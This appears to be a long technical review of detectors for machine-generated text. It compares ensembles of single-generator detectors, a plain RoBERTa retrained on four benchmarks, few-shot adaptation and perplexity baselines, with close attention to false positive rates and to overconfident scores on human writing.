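Both ensembles call a text generated if any member does. Medicine has the same rule for combining diagnostic tests, where, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, it goes by the name "believe the positive". A generated text escapes only if every member misses it. A human text is safe only if every member clears it. If each of n members wrongly flags a share q of human texts, and their errors are independent, the ensemble's false positive rate is

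1 − (1 − q)^n.

| FPR of each member, q | Ensemble of 6 | Ensemble of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 11% | 35% |
| 4.4% | 24% | 61% |
| 7.6% | 38% | 81% |

Members that seem adequate on their own can therefore make a useless ensemble. If members' errors were independent, the larger ensemble would reach the observed 61% with an average member flagging only 4.4% of human texts, and the smaller one would reach its 38% with an average member flagging 7.6%.

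Real detectors tend to flag some of the same texts, so an ensemble flags fewer texts than the formula predicts. The members' own rates must then be higher than these estimates to produce the same ensemble rate. Whatever the overlap, an ensemble's rate can't exceed the sum of its members' rates, so the 21 members must have flagged at least 61% ÷ 21 = 2.9% of human texts on average, and the six at least 6.3%.

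Averaging the scores would avoid this problem but create another. Suppose a text by Falcon gets 0.9 from the Falcon detector and 0.1 from each of the twenty others. The average is 0.14, so with a threshold of 0.5 the ensemble would miss it. The any-detector rule is the natural choice when each member detects something different, whereas averaging suits members that all do the same task. Gromadzki and colleagues had sixteen such detectors but did not try averaging them. They also did not try stacking, which could have learned how much weight to give each specialist's flag. So their results are not evidence against either method, although neither could have improved much on the 99.6% that single models reached on this test.

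Higher thresholds would have only partly rescued the two ensembles, judging by their AUROCs of 0.867 for the six and 0.791 for the 21. If the curve of TPR against FPR is concave, balanced accuracy at any threshold can't exceed the AUROC. The best threshold on the same combined scores would then have given the six at most 87% and the 21 at most 79%, still far below the single models, so some of the weakness must lie in the members themselves.

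### What the members had learned

The general detectors only had to separate human text from generated text. A single-generator detector had the harder task of separating its own generator's text, which made up half of its training tokens, from text by people and all the other generators. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had to distinguish that model's text from text by the related Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy on the validation tokens ranged from 77.8% to 92.3% across the twenty detectors and averaged about 85%.

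Telling models apart is hard for other methods too. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a logistic regression identified the right model family for 80.4% of texts but the right model for only 49.6%. Part of that gap exists because there are more models than families to choose from. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that classifiers did worse within a family than across families, though still well above chance.

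Confusing two generators does no harm in the ensemble. If the Llama detector flags a text by Qwen, the verdict "generated" is still correct. The harm comes from what this training does to human text. Let P_G(x) be the probability that the member's own generator produces text x, P_O(x) the probability that the mixture of other generators does, P_H(x) the probability that a person does, and h the share of human text among the texts the member learns to reject. By the formula for the ideal score given earlier, a perfectly trained member flags x when

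P_G(x) ≥ h·P_H(x) + (1 − h)·P_O(x).

When h is small, the likelihood that a person would write a passage has little effect on the member's decision. Gromadzki and colleagues do not give the value of h, but it would be about 0.05 if human text were one of 21 equal sources. In that case, if the other generators were 90% as likely as the member's own generator to produce a passage, the member would flag it even if a person were up to three times as likely as that generator to produce it. A detector trained on equal amounts of human text and its own generator's text would flag the passage only if the generator were at least as likely as a person to produce it.

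Grouping the generators by family improved accuracy only for Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 85.2% on its own texts to 91.0% on its family's. The best detectors for the other four families scored one to six points lower than the same models had scored on their own texts. These figures come from different validation sets, so they are only a rough guide. Grouping should have made the task easier, because an older study, *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), found that a classifier trained on one model lost only 0.01 of its recall on other models from the same family but 0.62 on other families. The smaller ensemble had fewer false alarms, but its members were not clearly better detectors.

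The idea that a model is the best judge of its own text also gets little support. Sixteen models were trained to recognise text from GPT-4.1 nano, a model unrelated to any of them, and twelve did so more accurately than any of the twenty models recognised its own text. GPT-4.1 nano may have a more distinctive style. Testing the idea would require training an open generator and several other models to recognise that generator's text and then comparing their accuracy, which Gromadzki and colleagues did not do.

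They also suggest that their ensembles can identify which model wrote a text, but the validation figures give some reason for doubt. The Llama-3.1-8B detector correctly flagged 90% of that model's tokens and wrongly flagged about 20% of other tokens. If those rates held for whole texts, and the texts came equally from all 21 generators, only about 18% of the texts it flagged would be by Llama-3.1-8B.

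### The same rule with a joint threshold

The any-detector rule can work well with suitable detectors and thresholds. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS published before ChatGPT. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-base detector for each version, using only human abstracts as the opposing class, and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

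Together, the 23 detectors flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their errors had been independent, they would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³ = 20.6%. Their false alarms therefore overlapped considerably, but there were still too many for the rule to be usable as it stood.

Nakajima and Mizuno then calibrated the ensemble as a whole. They converted each detector's score into a percentile among its scores on human abstracts and took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the ensemble's score. They then chose one threshold at which the ensemble flagged 1% of the human abstracts set aside for calibration. They compared the ensemble with a single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions.

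| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Median TPR across the 23 versions | TPR on the hardest version, Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 23, separate thresholds | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Any of 23, joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One detector for all versions | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

Here the ensemble beat the single detector at nearly the same false positive rate, but its members had trained on 23 times as many rewrites. Training the single detector on all of those rewrites did not help it detect Muse-Glimmer. It caught 62% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites on average, and between 25% and 89% depending on how the abstracts were split into training and test sets. A different training recipe might have made better use of the extra data.

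An ensemble of specialists is also easy to extend. Before Nakajima and Mizuno added the Muse-Glimmer detector, the other 22 detectors, each with its own threshold, missed 17.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Adding it cut that to 1.4%. But each new detector adds false alarms, so the joint threshold has to rise each time.

The two studies used different texts and training methods as well as different thresholds. PNAS abstracts are much more uniform than a mixture of tweets, essays and stories, and Nakajima and Mizuno trained whole encoders rather than only an output layer. Their result still shows that an ensemble of single-generator detectors doesn't always perform worse than one general detector, as the 71.3% alone might suggest.

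### Is the comparison fair?

Gromadzki and colleagues scored the single models by token and everything else by text, so long texts have more weight in the single models' results. An average essay in the corpus has about 680 tokens and an average tweet 32, so one essay counts as much as about 21 tweets. Tweets give a detector less evidence, and a single model may misclassify many of them and still score well by token.

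Phi-4 would still rank above Desklib if its accuracy were measured on texts instead of tokens. Its error rate of 0.4% on 100 million tokens is about 400,000 wrong tokens. For its accuracy on texts to fall to Desklib's 88%, it would have to misclassify 43,000 texts, with only about nine wrong tokens in each. A text is usually misclassified only if about half of its tokens are, so these texts would have to average fewer than 20 tokens, well below the length of the average tweet.

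Token-level scoring is useful for texts that people and models write together. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) points out that a single score for a document can't show which parts a model wrote. Gromadzki and colleagues chose token-level training for this reason, but every text in their test is entirely human or entirely generated. The 99.6% is therefore no evidence that Phi-4 can find a generated paragraph in a student's essay. The term w₂·h_T may make that harder, because it pushes every token in a text towards the same label.

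The margin over the outside detector should be discounted more heavily. Desklib's model was not trained on this corpus, while the general detectors were trained on 100 million tokens from the same ten sources and 21 generators. It also processes at most 768 tokens, though that limit probably matters less, since the average test text has only about 280.

Part of the deficit of Desklib's detector comes from the threshold. It ranked texts well, with an AUROC of 0.974, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flagged 22% of the human texts as generated. The model card of *Gradient*, Thorat's competing DeBERTa detector, reports a similar gap on seven other test sets, where Desklib's detector averaged an AUROC of 0.921 but a macro-F1 of only 0.784 at the same threshold. Gromadzki and colleagues did not recalibrate Desklib's detector for their texts, and they did not test their own models on other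 people's texts.

Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from how Gromadzki and colleagues prepared the data. They ran a program that cleaned and normalised the generated texts to remove long runs of spaces and repeated phrases, but for the human texts they describe only filtering by length, dropping unused columns and removing duplicates. A detector could learn to recognise the cleaning. Nakajima and Mizuno avoided this by normalising quotation marks, dashes and symbols in the same way for both classes. They also kept each human abstract and all its rewrites together in either the training set or the test set, a precaution that Gromadzki and colleagues do not mention.

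These problems favour the single models much less against the ensembles than against Desklib, because the ensembles' members learned from the same corpus. The single models' lead over the two ensembles is therefore reliable for this data and this rule, but it does not establish how well they would detect text from a generator missing from the corpus. A detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a later Meta model.

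## A plain RoBERTa retrained on four benchmarks

Gromadzki and colleagues trained their own models on the sources they later used for testing, while Desklib's detector had not been trained on any of them. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that such imbalances are common. Researchers often publish a new benchmark together with a new detector. They usually compare the detector with a classifier that OpenAI trained in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text, without retraining that classifier on the new data. The new detector could therefore win because of a better design or just because its training data better match the benchmark.

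Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa on the training data of four benchmarks. It matched or beat the specialised detectors in most comparisons. It did much worse on topics missing from its training data, where it rated most human texts as almost certainly machine-written.

### The baseline that nobody retrained

Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) built *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that runs 36 text detectors through one interface, using their published weights without further training. It includes both sizes of OpenAI's 2019 classifier. The table compares the mean AUROC of these two classifiers with that of Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector.

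| Test texts | OpenAI, RoBERTa-base | OpenAI, RoBERTa-large | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, five generators | 0.700 | 0.606 | 0.958 |
| Stories, five generators | 0.686 | 0.492 | 0.993 |
| ChatGPT, three kinds of text | 0.692 | 0.630 | 0.922 |
| GPT-4, three kinds of text | 0.587 | 0.542 | 0.852 |
| Claude 3, three kinds of text | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.959 |

On stories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the larger classifier had an AUROC of 0.304, meaning it usually rated a human story as more machine-like than a Claude story. A new detector can therefore beat this baseline and still perform poorly. DetectZoo has no common way to retrain supervised detectors, so it is easier to compare a new detector with classifiers that have not been retrained. Another toolkit, *MGTEVAL* (2026), includes training and calibration.

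Of the four benchmarks, the complaint fits MIRAGE best. Its only RoBERTa baselines are OpenAI's classifiers, used unchanged, with AUROCs of about 0.51. The peer-review benchmark compared its detector with 18 others, including Binoculars, but retrained none of them on reviews. MAGE did fine-tune RoBERTa on its own data.

### Four comparisons

Shen and colleagues used ordinary full fine-tuning, with three passes over the data and a limit of 512 tokens per text. They kept the same settings for every benchmark and changed only the model's size and its learning rate. They took the specialised detectors' scores from the original papers.

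| Test | Measure | Benchmark's best detector | Retrained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs, reviews by GPT-4o | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor, 63.5% | Base, 100.0% |
| IntelLabs, reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Anchor, 59.7% | Base, 99.99% |
| MAGE, familiar sources and generators | Balanced accuracy | Longformer, 90.5% | Large, 89.2% |
| MAGE, new sources and GPT-4 | Balanced accuracy | Longformer, 75.8% | Large, 76.0% |
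| MAGE, the same with paraphrased texts | Balanced accuracy | Longformer, 66.9% | Large, 68.6% |
| FAID, familiar domains and generators | Three-way accuracy | FAID, 95.6% | Base, 93.7% |
| FAID, new domain | Three-way accuracy | FAID, 62.8% | Base, 72.7% |
| FAID, new generators | Three-way accuracy | FAID, 93.3% | Base, 92.7% |
| FAID, new domain and generators | Three-way accuracy | FAID, 66.6% | Base, 67.7% |
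| MIRAGE | AUROC | DetectAnyLLM, 0.934 | Base, 0.934; large, 0.963 |

**Peer reviews.** Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, collected 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. People wrote half of them and five generators wrote the rest. This is the IntelLabs benchmark. Its detector, Anchor, makes use of the paper under review. It has a language model review the same paper, turns that reference review and the suspect one into vectors a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

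score = a·b ÷ (|a| |b|).

Anchor compares the review with three reference reviews, written by GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, and flags it if at least one of the three scores exceeds a threshold.

RoBERTa's lead over Anchor is very large here, but RoBERTa also made much more use of the labelled reviews. Anchor has no weights to train, so Yu and colleagues used their labelled reviews only to set its thresholds. Shen and colleagues used the same reviews to adjust every weight of RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa could therefore learn patterns specific to these generators and prompts, which Anchor cannot do by design. The result mainly shows how much training on labelled examples helps.

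Shen and colleagues found the widest gap on reviews by Llama 3.1, which neither detector was trained on. Anchor is unusually weak on these reviews, detecting only 13.6% at an FPR of 0.1%. They are not hard to detect, since Yu and colleagues report that Binoculars detects 98.4% of them without a labelled training set.

In *MAGE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled about 448,000 texts from ten sources, including Reddit debates, BBC news and Yelp reviews, with 27 generators. The best detector they tested was a fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder that can read 4,096 tokens at once. They attributed its lead to that long window.

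RoBERTa-large, with a context window one-eighth as long as the Longformer's, trails it by 1.3 points on familiar material. When Li and colleagues retrained the Longformer with five different random seeds, its balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so both this gap and RoBERTa's small leads on the two harder tests could easily be chance. A longer window could hardly matter much here anyway, since the average text has about 264 words and fits into 512 tokens.

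The two models differed in size as well as window length. Shen and colleagues say they chose RoBERTa's size to match each benchmark's detector, but RoBERTa-large has more than twice as many weights as the Longformer.

Li and colleagues had also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, but their model reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 89.2% for the later one. Both models had an AUROC of 0.98, so they ranked texts about equally well, and most of the 4.6-point difference probably came from where their scores fell relative to the threshold. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes MAGE as especially challenging for detectors with a fixed threshold, which fits this result.

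**FAID.** Ta, Van and colleagues (2025), in *FAID*, sort texts into three classes: human, generated, and written by a person and a model together. Their 83,350 texts are student theses and paper abstracts in English and Vietnamese. The detector is an XLM-RoBERTa encoder that treats each family of generators as an author. A contrastive loss pulls the vector of a text q towards texts with the same kind of author (the positives) and away from the others (the negatives):

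L_q = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s_k/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the average cosine similarity between q and the positives, s_k is q's similarity to negative k, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. To classify a new text, the detector looks up the most similar vectors in a database of labelled texts.

In the familiar domains, RoBERTa made about 40% more errors than FAID's detector (6.3% against 4.4%), although Shen and colleagues call the two "essentially tied". The gap of 1.9 points is much larger than the 0.1 points by which RoBERTa's accuracy varied between seeds. RoBERTa also scored below a third detector, LLM-DetectAIve, which reached 94.3%. However, Shen and colleagues used only FAID's English texts and copied the other detectors' scores from Ta and colleagues, whose dataset is bilingual, so the detectors may not have been tested on the same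 texts.

The order reverses on IELTS essays, a domain missing from the training data, where RoBERTa leads by almost ten points. Further fine-tuning on a small set of labelled essays raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%. Shen and colleagues present this step as the fair counterpart of adding new texts to FAID's database, which requires no retraining. The comparison favours RoBERTa, because fine-tuning could change all of its weights while FAID's encoder stayed fixed.

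**MIRAGE.** *DetectAnyLLM* (Fu, Guo and Li, 2025) introduced the MIRAGE benchmark and a detector also called DetectAnyLLM. MIRAGE covers five domains and uses 17 generators, 13 of them commercial, to write new texts and to polish or rewrite human ones. The training set is much smaller, with 500 human texts, each paired with a version polished by GPT-3.5.

RoBERTa-base matches DetectAnyLLM in AUROC and is slightly behind on the other measures, with a TPR of 76.7% against 77.3% at an FPR of 5%. DetectAnyLLM's special design therefore gained almost nothing over a plain model of equal size. RoBERTa-large is ahead of both on every measure, with a TPR of 85.9% at the same FPR. The test already involves a considerable shift, because the detectors were trained on text from one generator doing one task, although Shen and colleagues count it as in-distribution.

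### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Shen and colleagues then ran each retrained RoBERTa on the other three benchmarks. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the TPR at 1% FPR.

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (base) | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE (large) | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
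| FAID (base) | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE (large) | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |
| OpenAI's 2019 data, not retrained | 0.605 / 11.3% | 0.725 / 19.7% | 0.459 / 1.1% | 0.511 / 2.9% |

A retrained RoBERTa detects an average of 88% of generated texts on the benchmark it was retrained on and 31% on the others. AUROC falls less, from 0.99 to 0.78.

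The targets differ greatly in difficulty. Every retrained model ranks the peer reviews well. The one trained on MIRAGE's 1,000 texts detects 89.1% of the generated reviews, while Anchor averages 77% across the five generators at the same nominal FPR. The 89.1% is better evidence against Anchor than the 100% in the earlier comparison, because the MIRAGE model had not trained on any of the benchmark's reviews.

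On MAGE, by contrast, models trained on the other three benchmarks perform close to chance. OpenAI's old classifier beats them all, although Shen and colleagues criticise it as a weak baseline. They attribute this result to MAGE's many older generators, which resemble GPT-2 more than recent chat models do.

Which detector does better on FAID's academic texts depends on the metric. The model trained on MIRAGE has an AUROC of 0.920 but detects only 4.2% of generated texts at an FPR of 1%. The model trained on peer reviews has a lower AUROC, 0.785, but detects 34.0% at the same FPR.

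For the MIRAGE model, the highest-scoring 1% of human texts score higher than about 96% of the generated ones. These human texts lower its AUROC by only about 0.01, because AUROC gives every human text equal weight. But they push the detection threshold so high that almost no generated texts pass it. If a tenth of the texts a teacher received were generated, about 32% of the MIRAGE model's flags and about 79% of the peer-review model's would be correct.

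Shen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of pooling the training data. They trained on three benchmarks, tested on the fourth, and reported only the AUROC.

| Test benchmark | Best pooled model | Best model trained on a single source |
|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| MAGE | 0.610 | 0.725 |
| FAID | 0.828 | 0.920 |
| MIRAGE | 0.868 | 0.828 |

Pooling beat single-source models in two comparisons and lost in two, but nobody could have picked those single-source models without seeing the results. Pooling is therefore a reasonable default, though it leaves most of the gap on MAGE. Three extra sources are too few to tell whether a much more varied collection would close that gap. The results also don't include a TPR at a low FPR, which is unfortunate given how misleading AUROC was on FAID.

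### Near-certain scores for human text

Benchmarks differ in topic, generators and how the texts were collected. To isolate the effect of topic, Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on nine of MAGE's ten sources and tested it on the tenth, with the same generators throughout. They repeated this for each source, using 500 human and 500 generated texts each time.

The average AUROC was high, at 0.934, but many of the detector's most extreme scores were wrong. Of the 10,000 test texts, 99.4% scored either at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and only 69% of those were classified correctly. Almost all the errors in this group were human texts classified as generated. Of the 5,000 human texts, 3,019 (60.4%) scored 0.95 or higher. If a tenth of the texts were generated, at most 16% of the flags at that threshold would be correct, even if the detector caught every generated text.

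Li and colleagues had found much the same three years earlier. Their Longformer misclassified 61.95% of human texts from unseen sources, with an AUROC of 0.93. Shen and colleagues also show that the errors come with near-certain scores, so a user can't avoid them by ignoring low-confidence results.

Training does little to discourage overconfident scores. The classes are easy to separate on familiar texts, and pushing the scores of those texts towards 0 and 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. The loss does not constrain the scores of texts unlike any in the training set.

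Li and colleagues also found that the human texts the Longformer misclassified had lower perplexity than those it got right, so the detector seems to have learned to label predictable prose as machine-generated. It most often misclassified short five-sentence stories, BBC news and technology news summaries. RoBERTa's two lowest TPRs in the later study were on the same BBC news and short stories.

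The detector gives 60% of human texts a score of at least 0.95, yet it still catches 58.8% of generated texts at an FPR of 1%. The threshold for that FPR lies far above 0.95 in most topics, and scores above 0.95 still help distinguish generated texts from human ones. A generated text may score 0.9999 where a human one scores 0.98. Spiegel and Macko's Mistral model similarly improved when they raised its threshold almost to 1.

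That suggests moving the threshold, which Li and colleagues did for their Longformer using 0.1% of the data from the missing sources, as few as four texts for one of them. They averaged the resulting thresholds and applied the average everywhere. The share classified correctly rose from 38% to 83% for human texts and fell from 99% to 81% for generated texts, which raised balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 81.8%. An FPR of 17% is still far too high to justify accusing anyone, but the adjustment required no new training.

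### Adapting with ten labelled texts per class

Shen and colleagues tried to improve the ranking itself. They assumed that a user has ten human and ten generated texts from the new topic. Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 texts would probably change a large model too little or make it memorise them, so they first trained the model to a starting point from which a few small training steps would help. Their method combines LoRA adapters with first-order MAML, a form of meta-learning (training a model to learn quickly).

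Each of the nine known topics serves as a practice task. For topic i, the program copies the current weights θ, takes ten labelled texts per class and makes three ordinary training steps:

φ_i ← φ_i − η · ∂L_practice/∂φ_i, starting from φ_i = θ.

It then tests the adapted weights φ_i on other texts from the same topic and uses the resulting errors to improve the starting point:

θ ← θ − β · average over i of ∂L_test/∂φ_i.

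The constants η and β are learning rates. An exact calculation would also track how a change in θ alters the three practice steps, which requires second derivatives. The first-order version omits that effect and needs much less computation. After 2,000 rounds, the program takes the same three steps with the 20 texts from the new topic. Only the weights in the adapters and the output layer change, about 2.6 million in total.

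On average across the ten topics, adaptation raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 58.8% to 62.5% and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.938. It helped in seven topics and hurt in three. The worst case was ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers that explain things simply, where the TPR dropped from 66.2% to 48.4%.

The 20 labelled texts may not matter much. In a separate test on HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, the average TPR was 87.3% with either five or 50 texts per class. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the performance comes from the starting point. They did not test the starting point without any labelled texts, which would have settled the matter. They also did not test LoRA without meta-learning, so some of the benefit may come from leaving most of RoBERTa's weights unchanged.

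### Why it can help to trust the overconfident model

The adapted model spreads its scores more evenly between 0 and 1, while the original one crowds them at the ends. Shen and colleagues combined the two with a weight that depends on the text. If p is the original model's score and q the adapted model's, the ensemble's score is

p̂ = w·p + (1 − w)·q,  w = 2|p − 0.5|.

When p is 0.5, the adapted model decides alone. When p is near 0 or 1, the original model decides almost alone. Take a human text with p = 0.97 and q = 0.30. The weight is 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, and the result is

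p̂ = 0.94 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.93.

The adapted model was right, but the ensemble gave it almost no weight. That weighting looks like the wrong rule for a model whose main fault is overconfidence.

It can still help because the TPR at a given FPR depends only on the order of the scores. For example, the original model ranks that human text as slightly more machine-like than a generated text with p = 0.96 and q = 0.90. The ensemble gives the generated text 0.92 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.90 ≈ 0.96, which is above the human text's 0.93.

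This works generally. Write p = 1 − ε, with ε small. The formula then becomes

1 − p̂ ≈ ε(3 − 2q).

The adapted model multiplies the score's distance from 1 by a factor between 1 (when q = 1) and 3 (when q = 0). The original model therefore sets the broad ranking, and the adapted model can reorder two texts only if their distances from 1 are within a factor of three of each other. For example, it can't move a text with a score of 0.9999 below one with 0.97.

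The close calls must account for nearly all of the improvement. Mean TPR rose by 10.2 points, or about 510 of the 5,000 generated texts, whereas the original model scored only about 60 texts of either class between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Held-out source | Original | Adapted | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit debates (CMV) | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Reddit explanations (ELI5) | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
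| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 60.2% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| Five-sentence stories (ROCStories) | 37.4% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Scientific abstracts (SciXGen) | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD) | 69.2% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Technology news (TLDR) | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| Longer stories (WritingPrompts) | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| BBC news (XSum) | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 50.8% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
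| Mean TPR at 1% FPR | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

Shen and colleagues write that the ensemble improves on the original model in all ten topics. That is true of AUROC, but the TPR on ELI5 fell from 66.2% to 63.6%, a difference of 13 of the 500 generated texts. An FPR of 1% on 500 human texts means five false alarms, so a handful of unusual human texts can shift any figure in the table by several points. Shen and colleagues also trained with only one random seed. The average is more reliable than the individual rows. On average, the ensemble closes about half of the gap between the original model and the 80.1% that RoBERTa achieved when trained on all ten sources.

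They chose this rule because it did best among several they tried on these topics, so the 69.0% is somewhat optimistic. But the alternatives scored much lower. Fixed weights gave at most 63.6%, and taking the weight from the adapted model's confidence gave 49.7%. A fixed weight lets q override even large differences in the original model's certainty, because those differences are tiny on the scale from 0 to 1. That may be why the fixed mixtures did little better than the adapted model alone.

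On HC3, a model trained on MAGE caught 89.6% of the generated answers at an FPR of 1%, the adapted model caught 86.0% and the ensemble caught 92.1%. These scores suggest that HC3 is an easier test than leaving out one topic, probably because MAGE already contains ChatGPT texts and Reddit explanations. Shen and colleagues describe it as harder, since the generator distribution changes as well. The ensemble's gain of 2.5 points over the first model is therefore little evidence of how it would handle difficult shifts.

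To see how well the two scores could work together, Shen and colleagues also built a rule that used the test labels. They divided the pairs of scores into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and ranked the cells by how much more common generated texts were in them than human ones. This raised the mean TPR to 76.1%. With 196 cells and only 1,000 texts per topic, some of the gain is probably overfitting, so a better way of combining the scores would likely add less than seven points.

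The ensemble barely reduces false accusations at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the original score p is above 0.81, p̂ stays above 0.5 even when the adapted model gives a score of 0. All 3,019 human texts that were scored as almost certainly machine-generated would therefore still be flagged. To benefit from the ensemble, a user must set a new threshold using human texts from the new topic, and ten are far too few to find the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of such texts.

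## Tests on other sources of text and newer models

RoBERTa's trouble with unfamiliar topics may be specific to RoBERTa or common to all trained detectors. Baidya and colleagues trained several kinds of detector on the same two sets of answers and tested each kind on both. Other researchers have varied the generator, including models released as late as 2026, or the task people give it.

### Encoders, a small network and style features

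The first corpus, HC3, has 23,363 questions, each with a human answer and one by ChatGPT. The second, ELI5, has 15,000 questions from a Reddit forum, each with a human answer and one by Mistral-7B. Baidya and colleagues trained five encoders, a small convolutional network that classifies text only by runs of two to five tokens, and the style classifier mentioned earlier, which uses boosted decision trees. Their baseline was a random forest (a vote of many decision trees) with 22 simpler features. The table gives the AUROC, with the training corpus before the arrow and the test corpus after it.

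| Detector | HC3 → HC3 | HC3 → ELI5 | ELI5 → ELI5 | ELI5 → HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.932 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.931 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| Style classifier | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
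| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

Four of the encoders reached at least 0.994 on the corpus they were trained on. The paper's abstract gives that figure for all five, but DeBERTa got only 0.991 and 0.953. Since DeBERTa won the English task at COLING, its last place among the encoders here may be due to how it was trained. Baidya and colleagues gave every encoder a single pass over the data and had to work around numerical problems with DeBERTa.

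The style classifier and the convolutional network matched the best encoders on familiar text, although the network has under 5 million weights. Both fell well below RoBERTa on the other corpus.

The HC3-trained DeBERTa gave human answers an average score of 0.85 on ELI5 but only 0.22 on HC3. Different topics can hardly explain such a large gap, because about 69% of HC3's questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5's. The main difference between the corpora should be the generator, but their compilers may also have cleaned the human answers differently, which could explain the gap.

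The ranking changes again at a threshold of 0.5. RoBERTa, trained on HC3, had the highest AUROC on ELI5, but its accuracy of 80% implies that it flagged about 40% of the human answers. The style classifier's accuracy was 73%, and its average scores suggest that it flagged few human answers but missed about half of Mistral's. DistilBERT, which has about half as many weights as RoBERTa, had the best accuracy, 88%. Because RoBERTa and the style classifier made opposite errors, they are good candidates for an ensemble, which Baidya and colleagues leave to future work.

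They attribute the style classifier's results on unfamiliar text to one feature in particular, the coefficient of variation of sentence perplexity:

CV = σ ÷ μ,

where μ is the average perplexity of a text's sentences and σ their standard deviation. People tend to mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a model's sentences are more uniformly predictable. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment removes this feature alone. The larger feature set as a whole clearly helped, since a random forest that used it scored 0.885 from ELI5 to HC3, against 0.634 with the 22 simpler features.

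Baidya and colleagues also had five small open models answer questions from both corpora. On HC3's questions, the RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's answers still had an AUROC of at least 0.976 for every model, so changing the generator alone reduced detection little. On ELI5's questions, the AUROC fell to 0.858 for the hardest model to detect, Qwen2.5-1.5B. To catch 95% of that model's answers, the detector would have had to flag 41% of the human answers.

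### Perplexity and prompted chat models

A perplexity score needs no labelled texts, so it can't overfit to HC3 or ELI5. The median perplexity under GPT-2 Small on HC3 was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. On ELI5, it was 40 for human answers and 18 for Mistral's.

Baidya and colleagues call this a "polarity inversion". A score that rises with perplexity gives human text the higher values, which is backwards for a detector. Reversing its sign also reverses the ranking:

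AUROC(−s) = 1 − AUROC(s).

Reversing the sign of the perplexity score therefore changes an AUROC of 0.09 to 0.91. The direction is expected, because Binoculars also treats unusually predictable text as generated. A programmer who gets the sign wrong could conclude that perplexity carries no information.

With the right sign, perplexity under GPT-2 Small had an AUROC of 0.91 on both corpora. On ELI5, it beat both the style classifier and the DeBERTa model trained on HC3. Perplexity under GPT-2 XL, which has 13 times as many weights, did slightly worse on HC3 and slightly better on ELI5.

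Prompted chat models did no better than this old and simple measure. The table gives the AUROC without any examples in the prompt.

| Untrained detector | HC3 | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 Small | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o-mini, scoring seven traits | 0.847 | 0.909 |
| Llama-2-13B, after written reasoning | 0.878 | 0.898 |
| Llama-2-13B, direct answer | 0.812 | 0.810 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct answer | 0.730 | 0.751 |
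| Qwen2.5-14B, direct answer | 0.669 | 0.729 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, direct answer | 0.565 | 0.507 |

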